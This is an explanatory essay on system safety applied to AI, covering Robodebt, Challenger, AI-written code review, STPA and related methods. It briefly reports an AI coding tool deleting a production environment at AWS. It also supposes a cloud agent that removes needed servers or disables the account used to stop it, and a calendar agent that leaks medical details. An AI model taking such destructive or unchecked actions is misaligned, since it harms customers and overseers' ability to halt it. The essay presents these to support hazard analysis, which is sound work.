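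Reliance on a tool can also reinforce itself, because a doctor whose unaided work gets worse has more reason to use the tool, which gives her still less practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

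The study compared different patients at different times, so it can't show that loss of skill caused the drop. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI. If lost skill were the whole explanation, doctors using the tool would have become worse within three months than they were before they had it, although each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. That is possible, but changes in the patients or the workload may well explain some of the drop.

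### Drift towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how an organisation can drift towards an accident. Managers try to save money and staff try to save effort. Both push work towards the limit of safe operation, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

Suppose a factory drops an inspection, which raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3% a year. The managers see the savings every month, but they still have a 74% chance of seeing no accident in the next ten years. If they treat each quiet year as evidence that they can cut a little more, the safety margin keeps shrinking. Often only an accident or a near miss interrupts this positive feedback.

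The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. The design did not allow for this damage, but engineers and managers came to accept the damage because every shuttle had returned safely. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety, since 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 12% at 95% confidence.

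The temperature forecast for the launch was also far lower than for any earlier flight, and engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the seals. Managers looked only at the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link with temperature. When the presidential commission later included the undamaged flights, it found seal damage on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

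Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object is not enough. The engineers did object, but their warnings could not stop the launch. An organisation has to decide beforehand which warnings will stop work, because otherwise it will have to decide each time under pressure to continue.

### How Robodebt created false debts

In its Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services removed checks that used to stop errors. From 2015 it used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for a longer period, sometimes a whole year. If the person did not supply better information, the department divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

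Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no income in the first fortnight and correctly receives $500. She then finds a job, earns $2,000 in the second fortnight and claims nothing.

| Fortnight | Actual income | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $50 |
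| Second | $2,000 | None claimed | $1,000 | Not counted |

Averaging makes it look as if she was entitled to only $50 in the first fortnight, so she receives a demand for $450 that she does not owe. Under these rules, the benefit reaches zero at an income of $1,100, so earnings above that do not reduce it further. Averaging moves $1,000 of her earnings into a fortnight where most of it reduces her calculated entitlement. The method was therefore especially unfair to people who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest.

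Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about income averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. He remembers thinking that the department couldn't possibly have done it.

### How the false debts got through

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and welfare records only to choose files for a person to examine. Officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and amounts. Robodebt was to cover about 867,000 discrepancies from three financial years, roughly 14 times as many per year, and the department hoped to handle most of them without staff.

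Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many letters went to old addresses. Some people who replied confirmed their total income for the year without any warning that the department would average this figure to calculate a debt.

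In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. If the same proportion replied across all 867,000 cases, the department could have expected to average incomes in about 520,000 of them. It treated silence as confirmation of the figures, so it could not distinguish people who owed money from people who had moved house.

Warnings from elsewhere did not stop the scheme either. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way payments were calculated would not change. The Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the department in 2017, used the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reported. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal,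 and the tribunal did not publish such first-level decisions, so averaging stayed in use even though people who won had their debts cancelled.

To close several of these gaps, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff, that the welfare agency bring important tribunal cases to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those cases. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions.

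The Robodebt scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which came from the next government, formed by the rival party, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

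Robodebt was mainly a common-cause failure, because one rule produced all the false debts. The missing checks allowed the failure to continue. Positive feedback may also have contributed, if the debts looked like savings and encouraged the government to include more years. But the full online system's results can't have prompted the first extension, which the government made in December 2015, nine months before that system started.

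According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. Keeping staff involved would have helped only if they had been free to question the figures. In a manual version of the scheme that the department also ran in 2015, staff used the same tax data to raise debts against people who did not respond.

### Does AI-written code outrun its reviewers?

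Software companies face a similar choice about human checks when AI writes code faster than people can review it. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

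Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, but the researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
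| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

*The first two rows are multiples of the level in early 2025.*

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. People commented on more pull requests, up from about 39 to 65, but could not keep up with the growth.

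Weaker review could create a feedback loop if it let through more defects and developers used AI to fix them, because reviewers would then have more changes to check. Suppose each change, including each fix, leads to an average of 0.1 later fixes. A hundred planned changes then become about 111 in total. If weaker review doubles the average to 0.2, the total rises to 125. The extra work is noticeable, but the total would grow without limit only if each change led to an average of at least one fix.

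He and colleagues found little sign of such a loop. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole (2.6 times compared with 1.8), but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were new or old. They also had no data on outages or undiscovered defects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

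AI reviewers can replace some of the missing human attention, but they may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. A company could test this by planting known defects and comparing how many its human and AI reviewers catch.

Studies of open-source software give mixed results on whether people review AI-assisted code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before AI agents came into use, and it then fell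 below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI received no explicit review before project members closed them. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable software delivery, though a survey can't show that AI caused the instability. One of the experiments He and colleagues cite found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to maintain.

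### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. According to its sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own tool, make changes to a system, and Kiro's approach was to delete and recreate the system's environment. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one part of China.

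Amazon called this user error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a manual change. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true, because the deletion required both the permissions and Kiro's decision to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted it, so calling the incident user error doesn't settle whether the tool added to the risk. But one incident can't show that AI tools cause more outages than engineers do. Amazon's remedy, a second reviewer, is sensible on either account because the reviewer could stop a bad deletion whoever proposed it.

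### The outages of November 2026

The ground stop and Microsoft's outage came within days of failures at JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. According to Walker, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. Chase blamed a software bug, United a technology problem and Microsoft a bug that was months old. None of them said AI had written the faulty code.

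The experts Walker interviewed disagreed about what the outages had in common. David Woods said organisations were cutting cross-checks and stress tests to work faster and more cheaply. Liz Fong-Jones said the outages had very little in common and had nothing to do with using AI to write code. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that people see patterns in coincidences. Woods could be right that organisations are cutting safeguards even if Fong-Jones is right that using AI to write code did not cause the outages.

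AI may also have contributed indirectly. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) relays a report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix weaknesses that AI had found. If AI helps attackers find weaknesses faster, companies have to install fixes faster, with less time to test them. This would be a shared cause, but it does not fit every case. The FAA's trouble began with the installation of a network device, and no published account describes that as an urgent security fix.

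The timing of the outages alone is weak evidence of a common cause. Downdetector, which collects users' problem reports, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the last 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Three outages occurring at random over 30 days would all fall within seven days of one another about 14% of the time.

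Investigators could learn more by finding out whether AI wrote the change behind each outage and whether a person reviewed it. They would need the same information about changes that did not cause outages, because at a company where AI writes 90% of the code, about 90% of outages caused by code changes will involve AI even if its code is no worse than code written by people.

### Can organisations prevent such accidents?

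Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. For example, engineers added metal plates to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure, but in 1966 the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow wanted society to abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

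In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with very few accidents. Staff in these organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, check one another's work and report mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, the people who know most about the problem can make decisions whatever their rank.

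Safety records can't easily settle this dispute. Perrow expected major accidents to be rare in any one system, and the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records. A plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has an 82% chance of avoiding one for 20 years, so a good record may reflect luck as well as good management.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, which organisations often explained away instead of learning from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the high-reliability view, even though the military had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. However, he thought Perrow had paid too little attention to conflicts of interest within organisations. He later argued that backups can also make people careless, because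 each person assumes that somebody else will catch a mistake. A programmer who knows that an AI reviewer will check a change may read it less carefully for the same reason.

Leveson and colleagues criticised both sides in 2009 for confusing reliability with safety. They also argued that some of the Berkeley examples were safer by design. Air traffic control, for example, is less tightly coupled than it appears because it keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This weakens the claim that good management explains the safety record of these systems, but also gives reason to doubt Perrow's pessimism, because engineers can sometimes loosen a tightly coupled system.

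Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson and think extra controls can help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system and keep that model up to date. The best remedy is to remove a hazard, which reduces risk and complexity. The Ariane engineers could have done this by switching off the alignment software at lift-off.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Kroll and colleagues list six failings that recur in past disasters and that they also see in the AI industry. Organisations underestimate risks, reward speed over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave users to take the blame.

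An internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. An AI company could make the same mistake by changing a safety test that its new model had failed.

These lessons probably carry over well, because they concern managers and staff more than the technology they work with. But the paper relies largely on cases that ended badly. Many successful companies also rush, so we can't tell from these cases how much rushing raises the risk of disaster. Kroll and colleagues are similarly cautious about remedies. They say researchers have seldom tested whether better documentation makes AI systems safer, and cite experiments in which people assigned to argue against a plan had little effect.

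Many software companies give an online service an "error budget". If the target is to be available 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. A team whose service is down for longer may have to delay new features, though managers can override this rule if they justify it. The budget is a practical precedent for counteracting the drift that Rasmussen described, because it lets everyone see how much of the margin remains.

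An error budget works only for failures a company can count. Robodebt could have been available 99.9% of the time while sending out false debts. High-reliability methods may also be harder to apply to AI because they depend on people who know their equipment well. A carrier's crew can work with the same type of aircraft for years, but a company may replace its language model several times a year, and what staff learned about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next.

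He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for human review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without review. The company they studied could have limited the number of changes that no person had read, much as an error budget limits downtime. The limit would have slowed the company just as it was trying to double its output, so its managers would have been under strong pressure to override the limit.

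## Which methods find these hazards before an accident?

To decide in advance which changes a person must review, a company needs to know which could do serious harm. Engineers use hazard analysis to search for such dangers. Older methods focus on parts that might fail, while newer ones also cover harm that parts can cause together even when each works correctly.

### Working up from the parts and down from the accident

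In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s, engineers list every part of a system, each way it can fail and what would happen next. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The method works well for pumps and circuit boards, because their makers know how they break. It is weaker at finding dangerous combinations of failures, because engineers usually consider one failure at a time.

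A fault tree starts with an accident and works down to its possible causes. Suppose an online shop goes down if its database fails or if both of its web servers fail. On any given day, the chance of failure is 0.1% for the database and 2% for each server. If the failures are independent, both servers fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of days, and the chance that the shop goes down is

1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.14%.

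The tree also shows that most of the risk comes from the database, so a third server would help very little.

Now suppose that half of each server's failures come from faulty software updates that both servers receive. Both servers then fail together on about 1% of days, and the shop's risk rises to about 1.1%, eight times the first estimate. The calculation is right only if the analyst thinks of this shared cause and adds it to the tree separately.

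In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manufacturer calculated that a cell in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction produced smoke and also cut the power to valves that should have directed the smoke away from the cabin.

Feedback loops are harder to fit into a fault tree. If one of the shop's servers fails, the other has to serve all the customers and may fail too. If the first then restarts, it has to carry the whole load and may fail again. Each server's failure is a possible cause of the other's, so the analyst could keep adding branches forever.

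Analysts can cut the loop in a fault tree by estimating how likely the second server is to fail after the first. If the original failures are independent and this chance is 30%, the shop loses both servers on about 1.2% of days instead of 0.04%. The tree can't supply the 30%, so analysts have to get it from a test or a model of the overload. An ordinary tree also doesn't show that the shop might stay down after the first fault is gone. Extended fault trees can represent the order of failures and repairs, but analysts still have to identify the loop before they can model it.

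### Safety as a control problem

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because rental cars on board would not start. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries' motion triggered the devices. Staff had to wait for tow trucks to clear the cars. Leveson and Thomas point out that no part of the cars had failed.

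Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about the results. Its decisions depend on its process model, which is its information and assumptions about the process. An accident can happen when the commands don't keep the process within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

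Missing feedback is another hazard. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals might have lasted, but adding the missing movement would remove the reason for the extra force.

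System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this view in four steps. Analysts choose the losses and hazards to study, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out why those commands might occur.

### A worked example: an AI agent with access to cloud settings

Suppose the online shop rents its servers from a cloud provider and lets an AI agent add and remove servers, change who can read stored files, and delete old data. The agent's task is to keep the shop running at low cost.

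The analysts start with what the shop's owners and customers want to avoid losing. They then describe hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses under unfavourable conditions. "The agent makes a mistake" would be a poor description of a hazard because it covers only one possible cause. The analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint.

| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
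|---|---|---|
| Customers can't place orders | The shop has less capacity than customers need | Capacity must stay above demand |
| The shop loses its order records | The records have no usable second copy | A tested second copy must always exist |
| Customers lose their privacy | Outsiders can read private files | Only authorised people may read private files |

The shop also needs constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if private files become public, somebody must detect this and quickly make them private again.

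The next step is to draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Managers set a budget, engineers give the agent goals and permissions, and the agent sends commands to the provider's software, which starts and stops servers. The agent receives measurements of traffic and cost, while the engineers receive a daily list of changes. The drawing shows two weaknesses. The agent could make hundreds of changes before an engineer sees any of them, and it receives no notice when the marketing department is planning a sale.

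In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to remove a server, they might find these:

| Way the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A server under an intruder's control stays connected | Outsiders can read private files |
| The agent gives it in the wrong situation | It removes servers that customers still need | Too little capacity |
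| The timing or order is wrong | It removes old servers before their replacements are ready | Too little capacity |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps removing servers after traffic starts to rise | Too little capacity |

The analysts must include the situation in the description, because removing a server is usually harmless and sometimes necessary. They then do the same for the agent's other commands and for the engineers' and managers' commands.

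In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that could explain each unsafe command, such as the agent removing servers that customers still need. Suppose the agent estimates demand from the number of requests the shop completes and sets capacity 10% higher. When customers make 1,000 requests a second, it provides capacity for 1,100, which is enough.

Then a fault reduces capacity to 900. The overloaded servers waste a fifth of their effort on requests that customers have abandoned, so they complete only 720 a second. The agent treats this as a fall in demand and reduces capacity to 792. Each further adjustment multiplies capacity by

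0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

After five adjustments, capacity is about 475, less than half of what customers need. This positive feedback continues even if engineers repair the original fault. An FMEA of the servers would list the lost capacity, but it could easily miss the agent's response because the agent follows its rule exactly. The shop could prevent the collapse by having the agent count requests received instead of requests completed. A separate program could block any command that would take capacity below a fixed minimum.

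STPA also covers safe commands that don't take effect. For example, an engineer might tell the agent to stop just after it has removed the account used to send that command. The shop therefore needs a stop mechanism that the agent cannot change.

### Turning hazards into rules

An AI agent may not follow an instruction such as "never expose private files". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards and then having separate software check every action before the agent takes it. The rules would forbid some actions, require others, allow some freely and make some subject to a person's approval. The shop could forbid the agent to make private files public, require a backup before any deletion, let the agent add servers within the budget and have an engineer approve any deletion of records.

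One study uses the example of an agent that manages a calendar. The agent moves a work meeting to make room for a user's medical appointment, then reveals the nature of the appointment in its message to colleagues. The researchers built a formal model of the agent's tools and used software to check every sequence of actions up to a set length. The software quickly found ways for private information to leak when the model had no rules, but found none when it had them. These results are preliminary and come from a model instead of a working agent, and the protection depends on correct labels for private data.

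### AcciMap and functional resonance

Jens Rasmussen, who described how organisations drift towards accidents, also developed AcciMap, a method for diagramming an accident's causes. An analyst sorts the causes into levels, from government and regulators through companies and managers to staff and equipment, and draws lines between causes and effects. An AcciMap of Robodebt could connect the misleading Cabinet proposal at the top with the department's letters further down and the false debts at the bottom.

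AcciMap suits investigations in which decisions made far from the equipment may have contributed to the accident. It is less helpful for finding new hazards because it has no equivalent of STPA's four questions about each command, so analysts mostly arrange causes they already know or suspect.

An analyst using Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations can combine. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then considers how normal variation in one activity affects the others. Suppose the shop's backup finishes between 2 am and 4 am, and the agent deletes old data between 3 am and 5 am. Both are always on schedule, but the deletion sometimes happens before the backup finishes. If the times are independent and spread evenly over each range, this happens one night in eight.

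FRAM doesn't normally produce a probability like this, but it directs attention to the overlap. It is most useful when people constantly adjust to one another's work, as on a hospital ward. STPA is easier to use when the analyst can identify who gives the commands. A fault tree is still a good choice for a known accident with reliable data on its causes.

### Applications to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE. The systems were a Dutch one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that adjusts insulin doses automatically, and image generators used to draft storyboards for videos.

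STPA's questions about unsafe commands needed little change, but the control structure was harder to draw because an AI tool's role can vary. A sepsis alert normally gives a doctor information, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert effectively controls the doctor. The analysis also found dangers that an accuracy test would miss, such as a doctor misunderstanding why an alert has appeared. PHASE extends the analysis to losses that traditional safety analysis tends to leave out, such as reduced privacy and creative diversity. It also includes checking whether retraining or new uses have made existing safeguards inadequate.

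The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the results against published research and experts' knowledge. The work therefore shows that one well-informed person could apply STPA to very different AI systems, but not that other analysts would find the same hazards. It also doesn't compare STPA with another method on the same system.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published outline of safeguards for an AI agent and identified further technical, human and organisational causes of failure. The outline was not meant to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

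In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in the nuclear industry, for AI. Assessors consider an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They then trace how these could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. This makes it easier to compare risks and to challenge particular estimates. The work includes a workbook for applying the method but no record of accurate predictions.

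The Australian report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways in which agents in a single organisation can fail together. Errors can spread, messages can be misleading, and agents built on similar models can fail on the same input. Agents can also reinforce one another's mistakes, act on wrong assumptions about what the others know, or pursue their own tasks at the expense of the whole job.

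*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents from different organisations and considers who can prevent each failure. The online shop can change its own agent, but if it shares a marketplace with suppliers' agents, it depends on the marketplace's rules. On the open internet, there may be no common rules, so the shop can do little more than check or refuse a stranger's requests.

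The framework traces a path from the conditions that make a failure likely, through the failure, to its consequences, and shows where safeguards could interrupt it. This helps assign responsibility, but the path runs in one direction, so an analyst who suspects a loop, like the one between the two Amazon booksellers, will need another diagram. The framework is also ahead of current practice, since the companies its researchers consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected their agents deliberately, except in programming.

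### Do the newer methods work better?

Leveson and Thomas, the main advocates of STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers' results are less consistent. In an experiment with 21 students, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) found that STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees, but took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both.

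The FAA sponsored a more realistic test, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Specialists from several aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already analysed with standard methods. They then compared both sets of results with safety problems from actual operation that neither group had known about. The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

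This is good evidence that STPA can add to a standard analysis, but weaker evidence that it is the better method. If any competent team independently finds 70% of the hazards, a second team will find 70% of those the first team missed, even if it uses the same method. A fairer comparison would also give a new team the same time to repeat the standard analysis.

The evaluation's key findings are the participants' conclusions, and it doesn't count the problems each method caught and missed. Its first author, Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants believed STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about the plane's accidents.

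Repeating an analysis may give different results. Adam Hulme and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability across repeated analyses. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds analyse a system and compare their findings. This should catch more omissions, but it multiplies the work.

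Estimates of how much work STPA takes vary. According to Mylius, two Google engineers spent five months on a part-time trial of STPA and found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The benefit was large for the effort, although Google judged it with hindsight. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a less successful government-funded project, in which a talented team spent several years without producing the expected results. An auditor then checked the team's work against J3307, an industry standard for STPA published in 2025. Many published aerospace analyses are also incomplete and have not been independently validated.

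AI could do some of the hazard analysis, but people would then have to check the AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with this analysis. It finds, for example, that such a tool could email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

A company with a long list of hazards also has to decide what to fix first. STPA can show that the shop's agent might delete the shop's records or overspend on servers, but not that one is a hundred times as likely as the other. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be better than calculated probabilities where experience is limited and the possible harm is severe. The shop could use STPA to find ways its agent could cause an outage, and a fault tree to analyse those whose probabilities it can measure.

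The best test would be to store each analysis before a system goes into use and later compare it with what went wrong. This would require many systems, because serious accidents are rare. Cloud outages are common enough to provide results within a few years, but companies would have to share their analyses. The aviation specialists saw a similar obstacle in manufacturers' reluctance to show regulators a more powerful method, which may raise new concerns and delay approval.

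### Drawing a control structure for a tool without a fixed use

Dobbe's point that safety depends on how a tool is used also makes STPA harder to apply. Rismani and colleagues found that "use" of an image generator was too vague a boundary for deciding who could prevent a hazard, so they analysed the creation and publication of a particular storyboard. In that process, the artist chooses the instructions, filters screen the images and somebody decides whether to publish the result. Doshi and colleagues likewise limit their method to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

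The supplier and the customer could divide the analysis. The supplier knows how it trains, filters and updates the model, while the customer knows who will use it and what it will be connected to. The supplier would have to state the assumptions behind its part, as the Ariane inquiry recommended for equipment makers, and tell customers when an update changes those assumptions.

If an agent acts through software, the analysts can start with what it can change instead of what people might ask it to do. The shop can't list every request its staff may type, but its cloud account has a finite list of commands. If the agent can use 200 of them, STPA's four questions give 800 cases to consider. If its job requires only 15, removing the other permissions leaves 60 cases and makes the agent less dangerous.

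This works only if each command has a limited effect. Permission to run any program is a single command, but it allows almost anything. A model that gives advice may only produce text, and the harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. The shop would have to analyse particular uses, and repeat the analysis when staff find new ones. It would need a record of what they ask the model to do, and someone with time to read it.

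## What can simulation, measurement and deliberate testing add?

Hazard analysis can reveal that the online shop's agent might remove servers that customers need. It doesn't show how large a fault would start the collapse, how fast capacity would fall or whether the shop would recover by itself. To find out, analysts can simulate the system, measure its parts or disturb the real system and watch what happens.

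### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s, describes a system in terms of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as unanswered questions at a help desk. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock.

Suppose a help desk receives 120 questions a day and can answer 100, so its backlog grows by 20 a day. The manager hires two people, who will each answer 10 a day after 30 days of training. By then the backlog is 600, and it stays there because the desk now answers as many questions as it receives. Because of the training delay, a manager who instead hires two people every week until the backlog stops growing will have hired ten before the first two are ready, even though two were enough to stop the growth.

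Analysts often begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows with plus and minus signs link the quantities. They then count the minus signs in each loop, following Maruyama's rule, to find which loops amplify a change. The diagram is quick to draw, but analysts need equations to work out which loop is stronger or when one takes over from another.

### How ordinary interruptions can overwhelm a crew

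Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, used system dynamics to study how small, familiar problems can together cause a disaster. They started from Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. A KLM crew was dealing with a diversion, limits on its working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these was very unusual, but the captain began his take-off without clearance and hit another aircraft.

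In the model, interruptions arrive, wait in a backlog and leave when somebody resolves them. Stress depends on how fast people would have to work to clear the backlog in the time they want, compared with their normal pace:

change in backlog per minute = arrivals − interruptions resolved

stress = (backlog ÷ desired time) ÷ normal rate

interruptions resolved = normal rate × *f*(stress)

The function *f* first rises and then falls. A little stress makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog, so the feedback is negative. Too much stress makes them slower and more prone to mistakes, and the same loop becomes positive feedback because the backlog grows and causes more stress.

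Suppose the normal rate is 10 a minute, the desired time is one minute and *f*(*s*) is the simple curve *s*(2 − *s*). (Rudolph and Repenning used a different curve of the same general shape.) With a backlog of *B*, people then resolve *B*(20 − *B*)/10 interruptions a minute. If 7.5 arrive each minute, the flows balance at backlogs of 5 and 15, and the second is a tipping point. If a sudden burst raises the backlog to 14, people resolve 8.4 a minute and catch up. If it raises the backlog to 16, they resolve only 6.4 a minute and keep falling further behind.

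| Arrivals per minute | Usual backlog | Tipping point | Size of burst that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 7.5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 9.1 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| 9.9 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

A busier crew can therefore look almost as in control as a less busy one, even though its margin is much smaller. Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by 9% but the margin falls by two-thirds.

Rudolph and Repenning found a similar threshold in their own simulations. The simulated organisation recovered when arrivals doubled for one minute, but collapsed when they rose by 120% for the same length of time. As in a metastable failure, the system stayed collapsed after the overload ended. In one pair of runs with the same average arrival rate, doubling the standard deviation of arrivals also caused a collapse, after about an hour. Even at the lowest variation they tested, chance fluctuations eventually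 overwhelmed the system, after anything from 78 minutes to more than ten days.

### What a crew should do before the tipping point

Until the tipping point, working a little harder succeeds every time, so people learn that they can cope. Once they are in trouble, stopping to rethink the problem may make things worse, because the backlog grows while they think. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend questioning procedures when there is time and following them strictly when there is not. Everest climbers, for example, often agree in advance on a time to turn back, wherever they are, because thin air will impair their judgement later.

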